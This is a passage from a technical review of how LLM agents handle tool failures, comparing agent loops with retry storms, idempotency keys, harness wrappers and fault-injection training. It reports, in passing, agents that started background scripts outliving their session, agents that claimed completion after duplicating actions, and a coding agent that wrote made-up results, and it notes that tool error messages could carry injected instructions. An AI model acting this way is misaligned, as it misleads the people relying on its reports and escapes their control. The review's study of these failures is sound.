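| Request repair | Often not | Agents solved 26% of the tasks in which Tian and colleagues garbled or dropped a call's arguments |
| Cross-checking a result that looks normal | Often not | 18% to 28% recovery in ToolMaze |
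| Waiting before a retry | Unknown | An immediate retry works just as well in these tests |
| Safe retries after an ambiguous outcome | Unknown | The failed action usually never ran |
| An honest report of failure | Unclear | The tests score it in opposite ways |

The tests score an agent that resends a request instantly as highly as one that backs off, because almost none of their faults require waiting. ToolMaze's transient faults affect only the first call, and a timeout in Kraishan's trials doesn't recur. Of the 1,905 faults that Iannillo and colleagues injected, only 9 were transient or intermittent.

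Retries are also unrealistically safe in these tests. When ToolMaze or the injector that Iannillo and colleagues used returns an error, the tool hasn't run, so the billing agent could resend a failed charge without risking a duplicate. With a real card service, resending does carry that risk. Xu did count repeated effects, but those trials tested the software around the model, not the model's decision to retry.

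Scores based on task completion can also hide errors that the agent passes on. Panthi and Abdelfattah injected faults modelled on real incidents. In about one in five of the runs where they could trace the wrong values, the agent passed one on. Roughly two-thirds of the runs in which it did so still counted as complete.

This kind of scoring gives the lowest marks to agents that honestly report failure. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, an agent that said it couldn't search the map and offered alternatives scored 0 on every measure, while one that compared two programming interfaces from memory scored 4.4 out of 10 for completing the task. ToolMaze, by contrast, gives agents credit for stopping when no route remains.

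## Is an agent stuck in a loop the same problem as a retry storm?

An agent that keeps calling a broken tool until its turns run out looks much like a client in a retry storm, where repeated requests keep a service overloaded. Engineers know several ways to stop retry storms. Whether those methods also work on a looping agent depends on what keeps each problem going.

### How a retry storm outlives its cause

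Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that could answer 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. The client resent any unanswered request every four steps. The server caught up after a small surge in demand but never did after a larger one, even though demand had returned to 30.

By a rough calculation, the tipping point is about 140 waiting requests. A new request then waits four steps, so the client sends a second copy before the server reaches the first. The server now receives 60 requests per step (30 new and 30 repeated) but can answer only 35. The queue grows, waits get longer, and clients send third and fourth copies. The server spends much of its capacity answering requests it has already answered.

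Bronson and colleagues (2021) named this kind of breakdown a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. In their framework, a stable system has enough spare capacity to recover from a temporary overload by itself. A vulnerable system handles its normal load but may not recover from an overload. A trigger, such as a surge in demand, pushes a vulnerable system into failure, and a sustaining effect, such as retries, keeps it there after the trigger has gone. In a passage Brooker (2021) quotes, they treat the sustaining effect as the root cause because many different triggers can set off the same loop.

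Operators often run vulnerable systems on purpose because spare capacity costs money. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000 per second, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle.

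Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that fitted the metastable pattern, some only plausibly. Retries sustained 11 of them. In more than half, engineers had to cut the load directly, for example by dropping requests. Companies tend to publish reports only on serious outages, so we can't infer from these figures how common metastable failures are.

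An outage at AWS in October 2025 had a clear gap between the end of the trigger and the start of recovery. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a bug erased the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One is the program that manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting computers. The program must renew its lease on each server every few minutes, and without DynamoDB the leases began to expire.

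Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 AM. The program then tried to renew its leases on all the servers, but there were so many servers that renewals timed out before finishing, and it queued more work to retry them. It stayed stuck until 4:14 AM, when engineers began limiting new work and restarting its machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM it had all its leases back. The loop was the same as one caused by impatient customers, although here the program generated the repeated work itself.

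Backoff can also fail when a system needs it. In December 2021, congestion between two AWS networks led to more connection attempts and retries, which prolonged it. AWS (2021) found that a hidden fault in code that had been running for many years had stopped its clients from backing off properly.

### When the overloaded service is the model

An agent calls its own model more often than any tool, so a retry storm can form at the model too. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this on vLLM, a program that runs language models. The test overloaded vLLM for 107 seconds, then cut the rate of new calls to 60% of its capacity. Each simulated client gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds and made up to four attempts per call.

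With retries on, vLLM delivered none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the overload. Four attempts at each call raised the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity. With retries off, service recovered within the 12 minutes on all three models tested. It also recovered with retries on when the original overload was milder and left a backlog that vLLM could clear well within the 120-second limit.

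Zhang and Wang then tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Did service recover? | What happened to calls made during the overload |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel work when its client gives up | No | Not the main measure; 13% to 38% of later calls got through |
| Limit retries to 10% of first attempts | Yes | About half got an answer |
| Attach each retry to the work already running for that call | Yes | All got an answer, some of them late |

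Cancelling work seems to have failed because retries waited in the queue for almost their full 120 seconds. On the model that Zhang and Wang traced, the retries that did start typically had less than half a second of that time left.

The retry storm in this test happened even though every client was limited to four attempts, so a limit on each call doesn't prevent one. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also note that finite retries don't remove the problem. Exponential backoff did remove it in their simulation, but that may not hold when new clients keep arriving, since Brooker found that backoff does little in that case. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server answer original requests before retries, which avoids the delay that backoff adds.

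### How layers multiply retries

A large application often passes a request through several layers of software, and each may have its own retry limit. An article in the Amazon Builders' Library gives the example of a request that passes through five layers on its way to a database. If each layer makes three tries, a failing database gets 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 times its normal load. (The article calls these "three retries", but its figure counts three tries in total. Three retries after a first try would give 4⁵, or 1,024 times.)

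An agent has layers too. Suppose an orchestrating agent, which assigns work to other agents, has asked our billing agent to charge a customer while the card service is down.

| Layer | Tries | Total requests to the card service |
|---|---|---|
| Client library | 3 | 3 |
| Harness | 3 | 9 |
| Model | 3 | 27 |
| Orchestrating agent | 2 | 54 |

Each limit looks modest, and a programmer who reads the code for one layer won't see the total. If every request hangs for 20 seconds, the 54 requests take 18 minutes.

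Idempotency keys may not prevent duplicate charges. If the client library creates a new key each time the harness calls it, the 54 requests carry 18 different keys. In the worst case, where the card service makes the charges but every reply is lost, the customer pays 18 times. The worst case falls to six charges if the harness keeps one key for each tool call by the model, and to one if the key is tied to the order.

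### Agents with no limit at all

Some agents have no effective limit at any layer. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for "infinite agentic loops", in which an agent can repeat model calls, tool calls or handoffs to other agents without anything that reliably stops it. Their software maps the loops in a project, including those that an agent framework creates implicitly, and checks whether a limit covers each one. It reported 74 infinite loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

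| Form of loop | Confirmed cases | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow that can circle back without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

The LiteRAG project prompts a model for a plan, and if the reply can't be parsed, the code ignores the error and prompts again, with no limit on retries. An NVIDIA sample assistant handles an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again, so the input grows with each retry.

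A limit can also be in the wrong place. Suppose an evaluator keeps sending work back to an agent until the work passes. A limit of 20 turns on the agent ends each run, but the evaluator can start new runs without limit.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the sample, and the study counts loops that could run forever, whether or not they ever did. The true number is probably higher, because when Hou and colleagues checked extra warnings from two simpler methods, they found seven loops that their software had missed. The software uses static analysis, which reads code without running it, so it can't detect whether an agent is making progress. A program with a limit of 100 turns would normally pass, even if the agent spends 95 of them rewording the same failed search.

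### Loops without a failure

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to provoke loops in running agents that had chat accounts, email and their own virtual machines. They made four attempts:

- They asked an agent called Ash to check its files until nothing changed. Ash checked at increasing intervals for about three minutes and stopped.
- They asked Ash to write the time of each check into the same file that it was monitoring. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
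- They asked Ash to compare notes with a second agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the exchange after about six minutes.
- They told both agents to answer each other's messages with a follow-up question. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

No tool had to fail for these loops to start. In the last case, the instructions made each message prompt another, though the loop used only about 7,000 tokens a day at most. The background scripts are more worrying because they keep running after the agent finishes its turn, so a limit on turns won't stop them. Shapira and colleagues were trying to cause loops, so their four attempts don't show how often loops occur in normal use.

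### Did a one-second delay cause a 48-second slowdown?

A small disturbance might also grow as it passes from one agent to another. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, tested this by adding a single one-second delay to two systems, a simple two-agent demo and ChatDev, in which several agents design, write and test software together. They ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition and calculated what they call amplification, the extra running time divided by the length of the delay.

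| System | What they delayed | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | One model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Demo | One message between agents | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | One model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | One message between agents | 59.2 | 6.6 |

Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret the ChatDev figures as a delay that cascades through later steps. But a pause doesn't change the text the agents receive, so unless some part of ChatDev reacts to the time, a one-second pause should make a run finish one second later. Normal runs also differ from each other, as in Kraishan's tests, and one may need an extra round of review. The comparison includes this variation, and dividing it by a delay of only one second makes it look like amplification.

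Chance could explain the whole 48-second gap if running times vary enough between repeated runs of the same task. With 150 runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference between the two means is about 0.115 times the standard deviation of those repeated runs. If that standard deviation is three and a half minutes or more, the gap is within two standard errors and could easily be chance, but chance is a poor explanation if it is only one minute.

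Seyedghorban and colleagues don't report this variation or compare one set of normal runs with another. The means are far above the medians, so a few very slow cases probably account for much of the effect. A longer delay would be a better test. If the amplification is real, a 30-second delay should add about 24 minutes to the average run, whereas random variation would stay about the same. Without such a test, the 48-fold figure is weak evidence that delays cascade between agents.

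### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

Retry storms and agent loops both involve feedback without an effective limit, and layers can multiply the repeats in both. Both also build up a backlog that makes recovery harder. In a retry storm it is a queue of requests, and in an agent loop it is the record of failed attempts in the prompt. In the mathematical model in *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), clearing the context before a retry always reduces the number of attempts an agent needs. Clearing the context is similar to restarting AWS's lease manager to empty its queues. But it also removes the agent's record of charges that may have gone through, so the harness needs to keep that record elsewhere.

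The main difference is who is harmed, since one looping agent may not overload any service. Of the 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed, 65 could run up model costs and tie up the model service, but only five could exhaust an outside tool's rate limit. *RetryGuard* (2025) describes a closer parallel in cloud applications that add servers automatically when traffic rises. In these applications, retries between badly matched services raise the bill, a problem known as "Denial-of-Wallet". A looping agent can likewise run up its owner's bill while every service it calls keeps working.

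Many agents together can still cause an ordinary retry storm. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers, includes a simulation in which 100 callers switch at once to a provider that accepts 15 requests per minute. Even if they took turns perfectly, the provider would need almost seven minutes to serve them all. If each caller instead retried every second, the provider would initially receive about 6,000 requests a minute and accept only 15 of them.

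The two problems therefore need different limits. Stopping each agent after four attempts ends its loop, but a thousand agents that each make four attempts can still keep a service overloaded. A shared retry budget or circuit breaker can end the storm, but it won't stop two agents from messaging each other endlessly if every message succeeds.

Repeated calls are also harder to recognise when a model rewords them, as the agents in Kraishan's tests usually did. The server can't put reworded calls behind original requests because the two look the same. Zhang and Wang's method of attaching retries has the same weakness, since it requires the call identifier and settings to match. Even for ordinary retries, OpenAI's Python library sent a retry count but no call identifier in their test.

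Finally, each repeat costs more than the last, because the harness resends the growing prompt at every turn. If the first prompt has *c* tokens and each turn adds *g* more, the total input over *n* turns is:

total = *n* × *c* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

If the first prompt is 10,000 tokens and each later prompt is 1,000 tokens longer than the last, 30 turns use 735,000 input tokens (300,000 + 435,000). Without the growth, they would use 300,000.

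| Turns | Input tokens without growth | Input tokens with growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 145,000 |
| 30 | 300,000 | 735,000 |
| 60 | 600,000 | 2,370,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 5,950,000 |

Doubling the loop from 30 to 60 turns more than triples the total. Caching the unchanged start of each prompt can make it cheaper to process, but the model still has to handle a longer prompt each turn. In an ordinary retry storm, every copy of a request is the same size.

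### Retry once, share the budget and check for progress

Retries don't multiply across layers if only one layer retries. In the billing example, if only the client library retries, the card service gets three requests instead of 54. The library should include the number of attempts in its error and mark the failure as final. Otherwise the model may treat it as a first failure and start again. The Amazon article recommends retrying at a single point for lightweight operations, and notes that retrying at the top layer can waste work already done by the layers below. For an agent, a retry at the top may mean running the whole task again, including its model calls.

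Limits should also cover everything that a task starts. Hou and colleagues recommend that agent frameworks set default budgets, pass them along the whole path of a loop and warn programmers about any loop without a budget. If the orchestrating agent has a budget of six requests to the card service and every layer below it shares that budget, the service gets at most six requests, however many attempts each layer allows.

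The layers have to share one budget. If an orchestrating agent has 30 turns left and gives each of five helpers a limit of 30, they can use 150 between them. The orchestrator should divide its remaining turns among the helpers or make them all use one counter. A token budget is also useful because it accounts for the growing prompt. In the example above, a limit of 300,000 input tokens would allow only 16 full turns. Background scripts and scheduled jobs need an expiry time, since they use neither turns nor tokens while they run.

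Even a well-placed budget lets an agent waste everything up to the limit, and a tight one may stop useful work. The harness should therefore check for progress as well as count turns. For the billing agent, it could count the orders read, cards charged and receipts sent, and step in if none of these counts changes for ten turns. It can also compare results instead of requests, so that three differently worded searches that return the same error count as one failure repeated three times. An agent waiting for a slow service may make no visible progress for good reason, so waiting should be a separate action with its own time limit.

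A long exchange isn't proof of a loop. Before their planned tests, Shapira and colleagues saw two agents that seemed unable to stop replying to each other, and the agents' owner shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages. A check can also miss a real loop. During their nine-day conversation, Ash and Flux designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, which a check that looked only for new text or new files would have counted as progress. The harness has to measure progress against what the user asked for, which is easy for 20 unpaid orders but much harder for an open-ended request to "compare notes".

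## Which behaviours belong in the model, and which in the harness or the tool?

Ordinary software has to keep a shared retry budget, because a model can't see how many requests other agents have sent. Most other recovery behaviours could go in more than one place. To avoid charging a card twice, for example, the model could check for an earlier charge before it retries, or the harness could run that check automatically. The card service could also accept an idempotency key, which would make the check unnecessary.

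### An experiment that varies all three

Li used LIMBO to compare these options. Its six simulated services handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, database records and software deployments. An agent gets a routine job, such as charging two or three customers and emailing the finance team, and Li injects a fault into one particular call. The agent can also advance a simulated clock, ask an on-call operator for help, and file a final report that lists any action whose outcome is uncertain.

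In four of the twelve fault modes, the agent sees the same timeout whether the request never ran, ran at once, ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it, or ran between 40 seconds and two hours later. The other eight are an HTTP 500 where the action took effect, an HTTP 500 where it didn't, a half-finished batch, a redelivery, a transient 503, a rate limit, a lasting outage and a renamed field.

In September 2026, Li ran nine models in a minimal harness and four of them also in production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). Li used the effect ledger to grade all 25,930 episodes. Within each comparison, the same fault occurred at the same call for every model and harness.

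### Where a better model helps

The table shows how often an agent duplicated an action in the minimal harness. The six frontier models include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and the two weaker ones are MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the totals because it completed only 87% of its episodes.

| Fault | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
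| Action took effect, but the network lost the reply | 0.5% | 18% |
| Action took effect, but the service returned a 500 | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | 56% | 70% to 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

After a lost reply, the frontier models nearly always checked whether the action had taken effect before repeating it. This caution rarely stopped them from acting when a retry was needed. When the original request had never run, agents completed 99% of the tasks and caused duplicates in 0.6%.

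The same check fails after a late commit. Frontier models' duplicate rates in this case ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one episode, Astra asked the operator about an unconfirmed LinkedIn post instead of publishing it again. Across all models, 99% of the 84 episodes in which the agent did not resend the request ended without a duplicate.

In 123 episodes, the agent waited at least a minute before resending the request. This caused a duplicate every time, because the original request always runs eventually in these episodes. If an email goes out after 90 seconds and the sent folder runs two minutes behind, the email appears there after 210 seconds. Nearly all of these agents waited only for the folder's delay, counting from the error, and didn't allow for the time before the email went out.

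With redelivery, eight of the nine models caused duplicates in 74% or 75% of episodes, presumably because about that share of the tested actions had no protection against repeats. The figure therefore reflects LIMBO's mix of tools and isn't an estimate of how often redelivery causes harm elsewhere.

Li also estimated how much each factor contributed to the differences between episodes. When an immediate read-back could determine the outcome, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variance and the tool contract for 30%. When a read-back couldn't determine it, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. Li chose this split after planning the study, so it is exploratory, although the proofs about late commits and keys predict the same pattern.

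The shares also depend on which models Li compared. The tests of production harnesses used only frontier models, which behave more alike, so the model's share where a read-back works fell to 39%.

### Instructions and documentation

Every LIMBO task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed it for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% where a read-back could show whether the action had happened, and from 58% to 71% after late commits. They barely changed for redelivery (74% to 75%). Where a read-back works, most of the rise came from the weaker models, which went from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models went from 4% to 7%. Frontier models seem to have learned to check without the reminder that weaker ones need, and a harness can add that reminder to every prompt.

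The tool's documentation matters too, because an agent can't allow for a delay it doesn't know about. When Li deleted every statement about how far each list lags, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in a matched set of episodes.

### Changing the tool contract

Li then added an optional idempotency key to every action that needed one. Agents attached a key in 98% of the episodes with faults, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4% with no other change. The table shows the results for each of the four models in this test.

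| Fault | Original tools | Keys available | Keys available and harness attaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Misleading 500 | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Partial batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

Li gave one version of the harness perfect knowledge of every request, including those still in flight, and it reached exactly-once success in only 87% of episodes. Nearly all of its remaining duplicates came from redelivery to tools that don't accept idempotency keys. When every action accepted a key and the harness attached them, success reached 99%, which no harness could have achieved with the original tools.

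Waiting is the main alternative to keys. In Li's tests with long delays, described earlier, waiting an hour was less reliable than keys and far slower. Even a harness given the exact time each request would run needed almost 20 simulated minutes per episode to reach 99%. Waiting works better when the delay is short and known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes did better than keys, which reached only 93% even when the harness helped attach them.

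An out-of-date read-back can be worse than none. After faults in which the action took effect, frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of the unprotected actions they could check, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't check, they asked the operator in 87% of episodes. LIMBO's operator always knows the true outcome, but a real operator might be looking at the same out-of-date list.

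### What an MCP tool can promise

MCP has no standard field for an idempotency key, but it does have a set of annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026), four of which are yes-or-no hints about a tool's behaviour.

| Annotation | What "yes" means | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | No |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, rather than only add to it | Yes |
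| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | No |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

A harness could use idempotentHint to decide when to retry a timed-out call automatically, but the server supplies the hint, and the specification requires clients to treat it as untrusted unless they trust the server. If a programmer marks a charge tool as idempotent by mistake, an automatic retry could charge the customer twice. The MCP maintainers list safe retries as a use for this hint. They also argue that a feature whose value depends on its being true should be an enforced contract, and by that standard the hint isn't enough for payments.

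In *wip*, MarlzRana (2026) proposed a standard idempotency key that an MCP client would resend when it retries a timed-out call. A maintainer closed the draft the same day, March 24, because a software library can't add fields that the specification lacks. The maintainers had left idempotency keys for a later proposal, which nobody had filed yet.

The July specification didn't add an idempotency key either, judging by Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). But if a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client now has to send the call again as a new request with a new ID. The server therefore can't use the request ID to recognise a repeat, which makes a key among the tool's own arguments more important.

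Model Context Protocol (2026) describes an optional extension called Tasks that helps with slow calls. The server can answer a call with a handle, which the client then uses to check the status. This resolves many timeouts, but if the network loses the reply containing the handle, the client can't look it up, because the new version removed the command that lists tasks.

Servers can also issue their own IDs, such as a basket ID, for the model to pass back in later calls. A billing tool could have the agent first request a payment ID, which charges nobody, and then confirm the payment with that ID. If the service accepts each ID only once, the agent could repeat either call without charging the customer twice.

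### How a harness can help or do harm

Many client libraries retry failed calls without notifying the program that uses them. When Li put such retries between the agent and LIMBO's tools, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. The harness resent each call up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a rate limit, so it often repeated an action that had already taken effect before any error reached the model.

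Task success stayed at almost 100%, and the agents used 30% fewer tokens. This harness would have scored highest in the study on a test that ignored duplicates.

Hidden retries did no such damage when Li limited them to statuses 429 and 503, which in LIMBO always mean that the request never ran. Real services may be less consistent, so a harness should retry silently only when the call changes nothing, carries a valid idempotency key, or gets an error that, according to the service's documentation, means the request never ran.

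The wrapper in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* handles ambiguous errors without exposing the ambiguity to the model. After such an error, it pauses and queries the service. It returns success if the action took effect and resends the call with the original idempotency key if it didn't. If the answer is unclear, it waits and checks again, up to a limit.

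Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper with Gemini Flash-Lite on two tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20%, and task success rose from 64% to 100%. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did about as well as the full wrapper, so most of the benefit came from checking. The duplicates in 20% of runs suggest the keys didn't fully protect the calls, since a service that enforced one key per action would have allowed none.

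The comparison agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so the gains measure the harm from blind retries. A careful model would gain less. When Li added the same kind of check to four models, exactly-once success hardly changed for the three stronger ones and rose from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code.

Li also tested a fuller wrapper, the guard. It attaches keys where the tool accepts them, allows for the list's delay when it checks, and blocks repeats it can't verify. It also reports unknown outcomes to the model. With the original tools, the guard raised MAI-Code from 59% to 76% but left Claude Opus 5.5 at 77%.

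With GPT-6 Sol, the guard raised the duplicate rate in late-commit episodes from 50% to 71%. According to its message, the guard would check before any identical retry. Sol then relied on that check more often and asked the operator less often, in 3% of these episodes instead of 12%, but the check couldn't detect requests still in flight. Harness messages should therefore not imply that the harness can resolve an outcome when it can't.

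The choice of production harness mattered much less than these additions. With the original tools, agents duplicated actions in 26% to 30% of episodes in all four harnesses. With idempotency keys on every action, GPT-5.6 Sol caused no duplicates in any of them. Li gave the harnesses the same instructions and limited them to LIMBO's tools where possible, which removed some of their usual differences.

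### Surviving a crash of the harness

A harness can also fail partway through a task. Durable-execution systems handle this by saving the result of each completed step in a log. After a crash, the program restarts and reads those results from the log instead of repeating the steps. If the billing agent's harness crashes on the 15th of 20 orders, it can resume there without charging the first 14 customers again.

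An agent's log has to include the model's replies as well as the tool results, because a model may choose a different action when asked again. AgentRewind, one of the systems Li reviews, can return an agent's context and files to an earlier point. It treats outside calls as irreversible and takes their results from its log. Other systems, such as SagaLLM, can undo earlier actions when a later one fails, which can work for a database record but not for an email.

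If the harness crashes after an action takes effect but before recording it, as in the *Nexus* test, the log can't show whether the action happened. The harness should therefore save the idempotency key before it sends the charge, so that it can resend the charge with the same key after restarting.

### How to pass an error to the model

When the harness can't resolve a failure, it has to report it to the model. Woo and colleagues used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to test how much the placement of this message matters. They compared leaving the error in the tool's result with restating it in the user turn. In some versions, they added a sentence of guidance, such as advice to repeat the call.

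When the error stayed in the tool's result without guidance, five of the first six models repeated the call after at most 37% of transient errors. When the error was in a note instead, the same five nearly always acted correctly on errors they could recover from. But the version with the note also removed the failed call from the conversation, and Llama 3.1 8B then kept calling tools after errors it couldn't fix. It stopped in none of 60 trials, even when the note told it not to call any tool again, but in 59 of 60 when the note came in a new user message after the failed call.

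Woo and colleagues built the new-message version into software that runs models. On ToolMaze, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks. The software inferred the type of error from its wording and gave the right guidance for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A harness that was given the type of every injected fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher. It would therefore help if tools labelled their errors as temporary, correctable or permanent.

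The note also seemed to make a coding agent more honest in a small test. When a service refused access to some data, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the note. Without the note, it reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of made-up results in the other 5.

These tests mostly measure whether a model follows advice, since the guidance names the right action. Telling a model that a retry should succeed could lead to a second charge, so Woo and colleagues would limit such notes to calls that are safe to repeat. Moving a tool's text into a user message also gives the text more authority, which a malicious tool could exploit by putting instructions in its error message.

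### The case for fixed code

Fixed code can wait without using model turns, measure time from the original request, and apply the same rule on every call. It can also be short, as Li's guard is under 200 lines. A programmer can test such code against every known fault before anyone uses it, whereas a model may respond differently to the same fault the next time. If a model attaches a key to 98% of its charges, a shop with 10,000 charges has about 200 without one.

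AWS warns against using the same retry settings for every tool, because they can cause too many retries for a tool that is permanently down and too few for one with a brief fault.

Fixed code is also better suited than the model to keeping the record behind the final report. Agents reported completing the task in 90% of the LIMBO episodes with a duplicate, and in 80% they also listed no uncertain action. By a rough calculation from Li's figures, redelivery caused nearly half of these duplicates, so the agent often had no sign of a problem. But after a timeout, the harness can record that the outcome was unclear and attach that record to the report, whatever the model writes.

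### The case for the model

Code can only apply rules to tools that somebody has described to it. For each tool, Li's guard reads a contract that lists how to check an action, how long the check lags and how to undo the action. Mansoor and colleagues wrote their checks by hand for each task. An agent using an unfamiliar booking website has no such contract or checks, but a capable model can read the site's help page, find the list of bookings and work out for itself how to check an action.

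The model can also take into account what the user is trying to achieve. If the receipt can't be emailed, it can infer whether a text message would do or whether the customer needs a document for an expense claim. It can correct a rejected request by matching a renamed field to the information it already has. Code can do these things only for cases that a programmer foresaw.

In principle, the model can also take more care over an action that it can't undo. Current models may not do this. After an ambiguous fault in LIMBO, agents repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the agents took extra care. Until models improve, a harness should require approval or proof before it repeats an irreversible action.

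The table divides the work for an operator who controls the harness and has some influence over the tools. An agent that works with unfamiliar tools needs more of these behaviours in the model.

| Behaviour | Where it belongs | Reason | What remains for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Harness | It needs a clock and the tool's usual response times | Choosing limits for commands that vary in length |
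| Bounded retry, exponential backoff and jitter | Harness | Code can wait without using model turns | Accepting that the retries have run out |
| Retry budget and circuit breaker | Harness, shared between agents | One agent sees too few calls | Doing other useful work while a tool is blocked |
| Bulkhead | Harness | Code can count the turns and tokens spent on each tool | Doing the most important steps first |
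| Idempotency key | Tool accepts it; harness creates, saves and reuses it | Only the service can stop a redelivered request | Supplying and reusing a key when the harness doesn't |
| Read-back | Tool provides it; harness runs it for known tools | Code can allow for documented delays | Finding a check for an unfamiliar tool, and recognising when it can't settle the matter |
| Request repair | Model | It depends on the meaning of the request | Using the error message to correct the arguments |
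| Cross-checking | Harness for fixed rules; model for the rest | Code can check row counts and allowed ranges | Noticing a plausible result that conflicts with other evidence |
| Graceful degradation | Harness for approved substitutes; model for the rest | The best substitute depends on what the user needs | Choosing a substitute and labelling the result |
| Escalation and final report | Model, with the harness's list of unresolved calls | Agents often report success after a duplicate | Stopping when no safe action remains, and admitting doubt |

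## Can training on injected faults teach an agent to recover?

Even a good harness leaves some recovery work to the model, such as correcting a rejected request or recognising that no safe action remains. Researchers have tried to train models for this through imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce examples of good recoveries, and through reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

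| Method | Models | Training examples | How the model learns | Main baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALADIN | Four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B | Over 50,000 runs, 80% of them with failures | Imitation | The same models without this training |
| Fission-GRPO | Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters | 630 cases, plus the model's own failed calls | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same cases |
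| ToolRL-DR | Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters | About 3,900 cases with altered inputs | Reinforcement learning | The same method on unaltered cases |

### PALADIN: copying written recoveries

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, started with tasks from ToolBench, a public collection of tool-use tasks. They created each training example in three steps:

1. A program injected a failure, such as a timeout or a malformed reply, and cut the run off at that point.
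2. GPT-5 received the task, the tool descriptions, the unfinished run and the error, along with a list of more than 55 failures and their remedies.
3. GPT-5 wrote the rest of the run and marked the corrective steps with the word "Recovery".

PALADIN then trained the agent to reproduce the text of these runs, with extra weight on the marked steps. When the agent encounters an error after training, PALADIN also looks up the most similar failure in the list and applies its remedy.

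The remedies that Vuddanti and colleagues publish include backoff, a limit on retries and stopping:

| Error | Remedy |
|---|---|
| 400 (bad request) | Check the documentation, correct the request and resend it |
| 401 or 403 (no valid key or permission) | Stop and report the problem |
| 404 (not found) | Check the address, then try another tool |
| 500 (server error) | Retry with exponential backoff, and stop after three or four attempts |
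| 503 or 429 (unavailable or rate-limited) | Wait as long as the service asks, or use exponential backoff |
| Timeout | Retry with exponential backoff |
| Malformed reply | Retry, then use a more lenient parser or another tool |

These examples may not teach an agent to wait. In one of them, the model writes "implement retry with exponential backoff" and the simulated tool returns a message that the retry logic is in place, but nothing causes a delay. A model could learn from this to say it will wait without actually waiting.

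The remedy for a timeout is the same whether the tool reads a balance or charges a card. None of the published remedies uses an idempotency key or a read-back, so an agent that follows them could charge a customer twice.

The next table shows how often each model recovered from a failure. The third column shows results for a baseline without PALADIN's training. In this baseline, a helper model checks each tool call for errors and can usually consult a list of remedies.

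| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with a list of remedies | Trained on successful runs only | PALADIN without its list | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 24% | 76% | 33% | 61% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38% | 82% | 33% | 73% | 95% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 50% | 90% | 51% | 81% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 63% | 49% | 49% | 80% |

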